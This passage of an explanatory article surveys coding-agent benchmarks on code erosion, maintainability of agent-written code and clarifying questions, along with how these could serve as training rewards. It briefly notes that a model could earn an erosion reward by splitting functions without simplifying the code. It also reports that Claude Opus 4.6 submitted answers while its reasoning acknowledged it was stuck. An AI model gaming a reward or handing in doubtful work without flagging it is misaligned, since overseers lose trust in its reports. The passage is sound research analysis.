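| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 8.2 | 65.8 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3 | 74.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8 | 71.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3 | 72.4 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

As in METR's reviews, code quality didn't consistently improve with test scores. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same core score, but erosion was 0.49 for GPT 5.5 and 0.76 for Opus 4.7. From GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5, OpenAI's models got better at both passing core tests and structuring code. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, Anthropic's core score also rose, but erosion and verbosity got slightly worse. (The paper's text lists Opus 4.5 as having the highest core score in the original study, but its table lists Opus 4.6.)

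The study can't identify the cause, since neither company discloses enough about its training. The harness is probably not the main cause. Switching harnesses barely changed erosion for Kimi K2.5, which stayed between 0.71 and 0.72, or for GLM 5.1, even though GLM's core score halved. But nobody tried Claude in OpenAI's harness or the reverse. Some training methods might encourage long code, because reward models tend to prefer longer responses and GRPO can lengthen wrong answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that nobody has directly studied how either affects code quality.

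In the newer results, erosion was lower at the higher reasoning setting. It fell from 0.70 to 0.50 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.70 to 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra, although each checkpoint cost about three or four times as much. Opus's strict score didn't improve.

The newer results don't show that code quality has reached a limit. The best core score rose from 67.3% to 74.0%, while the lowest erosion in the table fell only from 0.49 to 0.47, but the lowest verbosity halved. Both quality trends are uncertain because Snorkel AI's page doesn't label the prompt used in each run, and several of its older rows match runs in which Orlanski and colleagues asked for cleaner code. The page's separate figures for wasteful and duplicated lines also don't fit its definition of verbosity.

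### Asking for cleaner code

All the paper's runs in that table used a prompt with instructions only to solve the problem and keep track of its dependencies. Orlanski and colleagues also tried an "anti-slop" prompt, which listed habits to avoid, such as huge functions and needless error checks.

| Model | Erosion, plain → anti-slop | Verbosity, plain → anti-slop | Strict (%), plain → anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|
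| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2 → 11.2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7 → 9.2 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8 → 9.2 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to a third. That is right for verbosity, but the table shows that erosion fell by as much as 57%. GPT 5.5's erosion ended up below the average for human projects, so the finding that agents' code is twice as eroded as people's depends partly on the prompt. GPT 5.5 also strictly solved 11 fewer checkpoints, though with one run per prompt, some of that drop could be chance.

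The prompt improved the first version of the code much more than it slowed the decline. On average, quality still worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 finished with better code than it started with. The better start is still a large benefit, since at that average rate GPT 5.5's code would need roughly 20 more checkpoints to lose its 0.28 improvement in erosion. A second prompt, which told the agent to plan first and refactor at the end, had similar but smaller effects on quality.

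Feedback while the agent works can almost entirely stop the decline, at least as measured by the formula. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave four newer models a report after each change to the code. The report listed every changed function with a complexity above the limit of 6 and included an instruction to bring it below that limit. On 35 SlopCodeBench problems, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. When the agents instead got a reminder without measurements, final erosion ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna.

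Much of the improvement came from splitting functions, as in the `find_matches` example. Chapados and colleagues checked this by merging functions used only once back into the code that called them, in programs written with and without the reports. For three of the models, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained. The code was still somewhat simpler, since those models' programs contained 14–21% fewer branches in total. No model's test scores changed detectably, although a small loss is possible.

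The two experiments suggest that agents can write less tangled code than they do by default. They also give trainers a reason to be cautious about using erosion as a reward, because a model could earn most of the reward by splitting functions into smaller ones.

### Longer chains in Multi-step SWE

A more direct approach is to grade the later work itself. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives agents 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, and allows two to four hours per request. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and updates it from Lua 5.1 to 5.5. Lua 5.3 treats integers as a separate kind of number, which changes the results of some calculations. An interpreter with all its arithmetic in one place should need fewer edits than one with arithmetic scattered throughout.

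Each step is scored as pass or fail, and most steps also include tests of what the agent built earlier. In the 18 tasks about speed, the program must also beat a reference solution. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed the whole chain in only 18.5% of its attempts. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not completed by any model.

Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass, compared with 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Differences in task difficulty could produce a similar gap even if bad early work didn't spoil later work. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, agents pass 90% of the steps in easy tasks and 10% in hard ones, and no step affects the next. Agents would then pass 82% of steps after a pass and 18% after a failure, because most passed steps come from easy tasks and most failed steps from hard ones.

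One task asks for a tool that processes Ethereum transactions, updated through 14 versions of the network's rules. At each of the first seven steps, between 13 and 16 of the 36 attempts earned full credit, so there is little sign that the growing codebase was hurting the agents' performance. The number fell to between 3 and 6 in the last three steps, which introduced difficult features such as new cryptographic functions. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate the effects of codebase growth and feature difficulty by starting agents at later steps with a reference solution.

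### Using later requests as a reward

The report cards in these benchmarks could also be used as training rewards. Suppose a rollout covers two of the online shop's requests, first the fix for "Men's Shoes" and then the change that turns "Café Chairs" into `cafe-chairs`. The rollout's score is the number of steps it passes, and the last column uses GRPO's formula.

| First patch | Step 1 | Step 2 | Score | Advantage |
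|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | passes | passes | 2 | +0.58 |
| Tidy | passes | passes | 2 | +0.58 |
| Untidy | passes | passes | 2 | +0.58 |
| Untidy | passes | fails, because the agent misses the blog | 1 | −1.73 |

If the trainer graded only the first request, all four rollouts would score 1 and the model would learn nothing. When it grades both requests, tidy rollouts get an average advantage of +0.58 and untidy ones get −0.58. The advantage also applies to the first patch, so training favors the tidy fix even though the trainer doesn't score tidiness.

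A trainer could also give later steps more weight. The benchmark *SWE-CI* (2026) does this with its EvoScore, a weighted average in which step *i* has weight γ^*i* and γ is at least 1. Suppose one agent scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 over three steps, and another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With γ = 1, both average 0.6. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the declining agent gets 0.47 and the improving one gets 0.73.

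Such a reward would still miss many design flaws. A capable agent may find and edit all three pasted copies every time, and then the tidy patch would earn no extra reward. In Orlanski and colleagues' data, erosion hardly predicts whether an agent passes the next checkpoint. Penalizing the agent for using time or tokens might make the reward reflect the extra work, but could also encourage shortcuts. The reward would also depend on which requests the trainer chose. If every training chain eventually added more languages, the model might learn to prepare for new languages in programs that will never need them. Code that an agent can extend may still be hard for a person to read.

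The reward would also be noisy. A missed edge case in step 1 can lower the reward as much as a bad structure can, and a failure at step 8 counts against good decisions made at the start. Each reward would also take a lot of agent time to compute, since the median Multi-step SWE task allows 16 hours of work, and a group of eight rollouts could take 128 hours in total.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on series of requests to extend its own code, although AI companies may have tried this privately. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes training on 10,159 tasks that each involve building a whole project, but from a single specification. The trained model gained 22.6 points on a benchmark of similar tasks.

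*SPROUT* (2026) comes closer in its method. It saves the agent's files and context after every turn, so that training can branch from the middle of a long task instead of restarting. On three benchmarks of long coding tasks, a model trained this way scored 13.9 points higher than one trained with standard GRPO. A trainer could use this technique to compare designs by saving several first patches, attempting the next request many times from each, and rewarding the patches that led to the most successes.

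## Is agent-written code harder to change later?

SlopCodeBench doesn't show how much of the agents' decline came from building on their own earlier code. One way to measure this is to give an agent the same request twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code. Two groups did this in 2026, and both found that agents did worse on agent-written code. Their results differ on whether that still holds when the agent-written code passes its tests.

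### One request, two starting points

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeThread, a method for turning an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. For the online shop, the researchers would take the project as it was before anyone fixed the "Men's Shoes" issue, delete the body of the helper function that makes web addresses, and ask an agent to write it again from a description. The new helper has to pass the shop's existing tests but fail the tests for the apostrophe, because otherwise there would be nothing left to fix in the second step. In that step, the agent gets the issue twice, once with the developers' helper and once with its own.

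Patel and colleagues tried this with four models on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Pro and FeatBench, a set of requests for new features. The table covers the 406 tasks on which every model produced a usable first step. It shows the change in the share of issues resolved, in percentage points, when the model built on agent-written code instead of human code.

| Model | Verified (99 tasks) | Multilingual (32) | Pro (259) | FeatBench (16) | All 406 |
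|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.1 | −3.1 | −7.7 | +6.2 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | −1.0 | +3.1 | +0.8 | −12.5 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −13.1 | −6.2 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −6.1 | −3.1 | −6.9 | 0.0 | −6.2 |

The average drop across all tasks and models is 5.5 points. GPT-5 had no net drop. The FeatBench column means very little because a single task there is worth 6 points.

Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once, and an agent often gets different results when it repeats a task. But chance should help both starting points equally. Their full results include 454 cases in which the agent succeeded from only one of the two. It succeeded from the human code in about 292 of them and from the agent code in about 162, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

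The filter after the first step may have affected the size of the drop. It removed agents' rewritten functions that broke existing tests, so the comparison leaves out the worst agent-written code. Patel and colleagues write that the filter keeps a large majority of tasks, but their full results for GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 include only about half of the 1,377 tasks they started with.

### Differences that the tests missed

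To find out what made the agent-written code harder to build on, Patel and colleagues analyzed 405 of the cases with different outcomes. They measured the first-step code's cyclomatic complexity, its cognitive complexity (which adds a penalty for nesting), its number of executable lines, and its Halstead volume, which depends on how many operators and operands it contains. None of these helped predict which starting point would lead to success, with odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relationship. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so cyclomatic complexity could still matter quite a lot.

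A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code handles errors or unexpected input. Suppose the shop's original helper raises an error when a product has no title, while the agent's version returns an empty address. If no existing test covers a product without a title, both versions pass, but a later feature that relies on the error will work only with the original. When the agent had made this kind of change, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

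Most of the drop remains unexplained, though. A language model labeled the differences, and a human check confirmed its labels in 48 of 50 cases. When Patel and colleagues asked the same model to trace the 262 failures on agent-written code to these differences, it could do so for only 54. The benchmark's tests may also favor the human code. Developers wrote them for a project that already handled errors in a particular way, so an agent's choice could be just as reasonable and still fail.

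A test could also check for an empty title. To the extent that such differences cause the trouble, more thorough tests on the first step would have caught the problem, and the agent's design isn't at fault.

### Code that already fails its tests

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for that explanation. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes starting from the developers' code, and also starting from its own. Unlike CodeThread, SWE-Maintain doesn't filter out bad code, so if the agent gets the first change wrong, it has to build on the mistake.

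Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, each with two models (GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), producing 1,996 pairs of attempts. The share of later requests that agents met was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. On the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so variation between runs can't explain the loss.

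They then separated the cases by whether the agent's starting code passed the tests for the earlier changes. The last column also requires every earlier test to pass at the end.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New request met | New request met and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
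| Passes, and doesn't already meet the new request | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

About two thirds of the starting points already failed an earlier test, and those starting points account for roughly nine tenths of the loss on new requests. Where the earlier tests passed, Pan and colleagues found no clear disadvantage by either standard. The drop of 21.9 points is partly automatic, because an agent that inherits a failure has to repair it without being asked in order to meet the stricter standard.

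In one example, the agent worked on a Python library that reads patch files. It had to add a function that accepts a patch as text, but its code discarded the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next request was to make another part of the library accept text too. When the agent started from the developers' code, it copied their correct method and passed. When it started from its own code, it copied its earlier mistake and failed again.

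Agents do worse as a chain of tasks goes on, but in SWE-Maintain, most of the extra difficulty came from faulty behavior that tests could already detect. These results weaken the argument that agents decline because they design badly and that training on tests can't fix it. A model that gets more first changes right will leave fewer faults for the second, so a model that improves on tests should also improve at maintenance.

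The 68% failure rate probably overstates the problem in ordinary projects. Agents in SWE-Maintain couldn't see the earlier tests, whereas developers normally keep theirs in the project, where an agent can run them. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous request, and a maintainer would have noticed that. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, some of which may have occurred only because the agent and the developers chose different interfaces.

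### Room for bad design

Pan and colleagues go further, concluding that agent-written code is as good a starting point as the developers' code when the earlier tests pass. They say their data exclude a disadvantage larger than half a point, but that is true only for the stricter standard. For the new request alone, the interval extends to a loss of 3.8 points.

Bad design also has little chance to cause trouble in SWE-Maintain. The median developer change edits 17 lines in one file, and the median project has 1,744 lines of Python. Of the 200 later changes, 55 are functionally unrelated to the earlier ones. In a large program, a poor structural decision might not matter until long after the third change.

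One of their own cases shows how a design choice can cause trouble after the tests have passed. An agent had to make a scheduling library called `parse_crontab` work with Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Later code used `xrange` again, and this worked in the developers' version but crashed in the agent's, failing 8 of 10 tests. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the project's developers wrote the later code knowing that their replacement was there.)

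The agent-written code in CodeThread had also passed its tests, yet building on it still lowered performance by an average of 5.5 points. Differences in the code may have been easier to detect in that study because the agent rewrote functions in the part of the program that the next issue concerned. The two studies also used different models. Both sets of results are compatible with a real disadvantage of a few points, but they can't show whether it shrinks as test scores rise, because neither study compares successive versions of a model.

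### The dispute over code metrics

Pan and colleagues also checked whether six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, predicted when it would hinder the next one. None did, but they had only 36 cases where it did hinder the next change. That is little evidence for their advice that practitioners keep earlier tests passing rather than review agent code for style or structure.

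Researchers were arguing about such metrics long before coding agents existed. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) reports that some studies found metrics useful for predicting maintenance and others found them ineffective. According to the more skeptical work it cites, size is the only metric with some predictive value, and measures such as cyclomatic complexity add nothing once you account for size. Long functions have more branches, so a complexity score may mostly count lines indirectly.

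The evidence is somewhat better for cognitive complexity. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) combined about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code from earlier studies. People took longer to understand code with a higher score and rated it harder to understand. The score was less consistently related to whether they understood the code correctly. A review in *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) concludes that there is still no reliable way to measure how understandable code is. One study it covers measured brain activity and found that complex algorithms took more mental effort even when their code was simple enough to score low.

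The erosion score in SlopCodeBench combines cyclomatic complexity with length, so it has the same weakness. High erosion is a reasonable warning that people may find a program slow to read, but it doesn't show that the next change will go wrong. The score can also miss bad design. Each of the shop's three pasted copies is short and simple, so they would hardly raise a complexity score.

### Merged changes in real projects

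Studying records from real projects avoids artificial tasks but makes it harder to tell what caused an outcome. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents and 4,027 by people, all from public GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. For 26,283 merged pull requests, it took the file each one had changed most and tracked changes to that file over the next 90 days. The odds ratios compare each agent with people, so a value below 1 means fewer reverts.

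| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 11.5% | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

Codex's low rate may reflect the projects and tasks it was used for rather than better code. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects that also had agent pull requests, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. Codex alone has 17,756 in the table, so at least 8,000 of them must come from other projects, where developers may revert changes less often. People also chose which tasks to give each agent.

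He also counted later commits to the same file, relative to the size of the original change. Claude Code had the lowest median, 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two groups are alike, was −0.33, a medium-sized difference. But most of that difference probably comes from dividing by size. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one changed 52, so both rates work out to between two and three commits. Without the adjustment for size, the difference was negligible. A later commit may also add a feature rather than fix something.

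*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 months of data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single software company. The company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Some of the increase may have had other causes. The researchers' main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

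The merge rate stayed roughly flat and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, which is some evidence that the extra code wasn't much worse. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or fixing new ones.

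The flat merge rate is hard to interpret because the company changed how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A worse patch could therefore have been more likely to be merged than before.

Starting to use AI was also associated with a much smaller rise in pull requests in older repositories (12%) than in those created since 2022 (44%). The 12% rise could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may account for some of the difference.

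### Why few reverts don't mean good design

Developers usually revert a change because it broke something soon after the merge. The shop's untidy patch breaks nothing, and whoever later has to change its three copies will probably edit them or combine them into one function rather than revert the patch. Kraishan identified reverts from commit messages, so he would have missed such a rewrite even if it had happened within 90 days.

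Badly structured code can become less likely to be reverted as it ages, because other code starts to depend on it. He et al. similarly note that their own measures cover short periods and miss maintainability, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

### When a person makes the next change

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain measure more directly how hard code is to change later, but in both, an agent makes the changes. An agent can read in seconds a 240-line function that might take a person an afternoon. When agents in SWE-Maintain succeeded starting from both their own code and the developers' code, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own. That suggests their code was no harder for an agent to work with, but it is weak evidence of how many hours a person would need. The maintainers in METR's study could therefore have been right to reject patches that an agent would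 have had no trouble extending.

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, did test people, in an experiment with 151 participants, almost all professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting programs to new participants, who had to extend them without AI. They found no significant difference between the AI-assisted programs and the others in how long this took or in the quality of the result. They measured quality with a score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, but the completion times don't depend on that score.

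The experiment took place in late 2024, when developers mostly used assistants that completed code or answered questions. A person was still in charge of each program and could tidy it up before handing it over. Patel and colleagues considered having people extend code that agents had written alone, but decided against it because they would have needed to recruit many developers.

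## Requirements that the task description leaves out

A patch can be correct, tidy and easy to extend and still not do what the person who requested it wanted. Surge AI's training seems to have made Kimi better at making sure the finished code meets written requirements. When a requirement isn't written down, the agent first has to notice that it's missing. It can then look for the answer in the project, ask somebody, or guess.

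### Why a test reward can favor guessing

Suppose a customer of the online shop reports that the link to "Salt & Pepper Mills" is broken because of the `&`. A developer could reasonably fix this by dropping the character, which produces `salt-pepper-mills`, or by spelling it out, which produces `salt-and-pepper-mills`. The developer who originally fixed the issue spelled it out, so the hidden test accepts only that version, although there is no indication in the issue or the code of which one the shop prefers.

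The table shows four rollouts, each scored in an environment where nobody answers questions and in one where a user does. An agent that asks and gets no answer submits no patch.

| Rollout | Score, nobody answers | Advantage | Score, a user answers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses `salt-and-pepper-mills` | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| Guesses `salt-pepper-mills` | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Guesses `salt-pepper-mills` | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
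| Asks which one the shop wants | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |

When nobody answers the model's questions about missing requirements, training discourages asking as much as guessing wrong, and the model learns one developer's preference. When a user answers, training favors asking, because it leads to the right choice every time and guessing doesn't. But a lucky guess still gets the same reward as asking, and because questions carry no penalty, training doesn't discourage pointless ones.

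If the shop already had a category page at `bed-and-bath`, a careful agent could infer the convention without asking anyone. Training on tests rewards this inference because it makes the patch more likely to pass. Such training should therefore make agents better at searching a project for unstated requirements, but not necessarily at asking about the ones they can't find.

### Removing details from SWE-bench issues

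*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents cope with missing information. It used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to summaries that describe the general problem but leave out the details needed to solve it. The agent got the complete issue in the *full* condition and only the summary in the *hidden* condition. In the *interaction* condition, it got the summary and could question another copy of GPT-4o, which played the user and had the complete issue. The instructions for this condition told the agent that details were missing and that it had to ask for them.

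All six models solved more issues when they could ask questions, up to 74% more, but none did as well as with the complete issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with the complete issue, Claude Sonnet 3.5 roughly 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 39.6% of the issues this way. Claude Sonnet 4's absolute score is unclear, because it is 41.8% in the paper's text but about 62% according to one of its tables. The summaries leave out more than vague issues usually do in practice, since real ones often contain code or an error message.

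A second experiment tested whether the models would notice missing details on their own. Each agent got either the complete issue or the summary, and could ask questions. The neutral instructions told it to ask if anything was unclear, and the strong ones told it that success depended on having all the details. "Missed" is the percentage of summaries on which the model asked nothing, and "needless" is the percentage of complete issues on which it asked a question.

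| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Qwen 3 Coder resolves about as many ordinary SWE-bench issues as Claude Sonnet 4, yet it never asked a question here, whatever the instructions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues added a compulsory question phase to the interaction condition, it asked six questions on average, compared with Claude Sonnet 4's four, and obtained slightly more information. They describe the model as rigidly following a routine for SWE-bench problems. Training in an environment where nobody answers could produce that behavior, but they didn't investigate the cause.

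Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 81% of the summaries and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 44%. Models can therefore get better at noticing gaps as their test scores rise, although Anthropic may have trained for this separately and the newer model ran in an updated harness. The experiment counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so it would also have penalized an agent that explored the code for a while before asking.

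### Newer models

Engineers often discover a gap in the requirements only after they start work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) recreated this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database queries. In each one, they removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information that the agent would need during the work. The agent could ask questions of a language model playing the role of a human, which supplied a missing piece only if the question was about it. The table covers the software tasks and counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts passed.

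| Model | Solved, everything stated (%) | Solved, agent has to ask (%) | Gaps it asked about (%) | Relevant questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |

The sharp drop in solved tasks overstates how bad agents are at finding gaps, because an agent has to close every gap to pass. With an average of 3.8 gaps per task, an agent that finds each one 35% of the time would find them all on only about 2% of tasks (0.35^3.8), and one that finds each 80% of the time would do so on only 43%. Trinh and colleagues also discarded tasks that models could often pass without asking, which removed cases where a sensible guess is good enough. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, and it is still low, between a quarter and just over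 a third.

In 45% of its failures in one category, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A binary test reward gives a model no reason to withhold a doubtful patch, which might pass and can't score lower than no patch.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested more recent models on 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, then builds the software without further help. The paper compared three conditions for two of the models.

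| Model | No client (%) | Questions first (%) | Complete requirements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking questions recovered 62% of what GPT-5.6 Luna lost to missing information, and 52% of what GLM-5.3 Flash lost. Of the nine models that could ask, GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks (67%), followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%). The models rarely misunderstood a requirement once the client had fully explained it, giving wrong answers about it 2.8–6.4% of the time. But the models had been instructed to clarify important details, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed the gaps unprompted.

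Some other evidence suggests that they might not. *CONTRA* (2026), which tested agents built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, found that methods letting the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, found that agents asked for clarification in roughly 3% of turns, though that might be enough if most turns are clear. Agents can also fail after they learn the requirements. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a simulated user reveals requirements gradually, leading models uncovered most of the user's goals but then forgot some of them or introduced bugs.

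None of these studies tracks how often models ask clarifying questions without being told to across several generations of recent models. They show that models handle well-specified tasks better than vague ones, but not whether that gap is closing.

### Rewarding good questions

A trainer can also reward the agent's questions directly. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They shortened issues from an average of 194 words to 11 and gave the full version to a user simulated by GPT-5 Nano. To save computing power, they trained the agent to name the functions that needed changing instead of fixing them. The task reward was therefore based on comparing the agent's list of functions with the correct one instead of running unit tests, but like a unit test, it checked only the final answer.

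The full reward had two further parts, one for the quality of the agent's questions and one for respecting the user's preferences, such as getting one question at a time. For question quality, the agent gained 0.05 if the user could easily answer everything it asked, meaning that the answers were in the original issue. It lost 0.1 for each question that the user couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would have required work such as reading the code.

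Sun and colleagues trained separate versions with different combinations of these rewards. In the table, the question score is the percentage of sessions that required little effort from the user. A session counts as requiring a lot of effort if the model gives a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake.

| Reward | Task score | Question score | Preferences followed (%) |
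|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task and questions | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Rewarding only the task raised the task score by 18 points, as much as the full reward did. The question score fell slightly, and the agent became worse at following preferences. Better task performance should have raised the question score by itself, since fewer wrong answers mean less work for the user, so the questions may well have got worse. This is one of the clearer cases of an unrewarded skill failing to improve while the rewarded one does, although it comes from one model and 200 training steps.

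The question counts fit the second half of the "Salt & Pepper" table. In a preliminary experiment without bonuses or penalties for questions, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and only about half were good. With both bonuses and penalties, it asked 1.10 per session, and 93% were good. The fully trained agent asked at least one question on 100% of vague requests, up from 50% before, but still seldom asked about precise ones.

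The effect on actual repairs was modest. On 100 SWE-bench Verified issues with vague descriptions, the share of patches that passed the tests rose from 29% to about 36%. With the original descriptions, it fell from 55.8% to about 53%. Either change could be due to chance. If the first is real, better questions made up about a quarter of the drop in passing patches caused by the vague descriptions. In a separate study, 33 participants gave the trained agent an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. They thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of cases, but some complained that its questions were generic or excessive.

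Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with rewards only for its questions. The model gained 0.3 for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of gaps in the task description that it had found. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, even though the reward didn't depend on whether its solutions worked. Training on database queries improved its questions about software, and vice versa. Each evaluation used only 30 tasks, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

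In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a separate model with 8 billion parameters to write a coding agent's clarifying questions. They rewarded questions that were relevant and that a user could answer. Missing details cut the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%, but with the model's help it resolved 36.8% of the vague issues. GPT-5's questions helped just as much, but it took 5.1 questions per issue, compared with 3.0 for the small model.

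Models therefore get much better at asking questions, as they do at writing tests, when training rewards it. Trainers can score the questions automatically because they know which details they removed from the issue.

That is also the main weakness of these experiments. If an agent working on "Men's Shoes" asked whether the old address should redirect to the new one, a simulated user who knew only the issue would have no answer, and Sun and colleagues' reward would deduct 0.1, even though the shop's owner might be very glad to be asked. The training teaches agents to recover requirements that somebody once wrote down, which is easier than thinking of ones nobody has considered.

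### Tests that demand unstated details

Hidden tests sometimes contain requirements that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks.

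In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude tasks of this kind when they built SWE-bench, but they missed this one. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. For example, one pull request fixed three problems with a mathematical function. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

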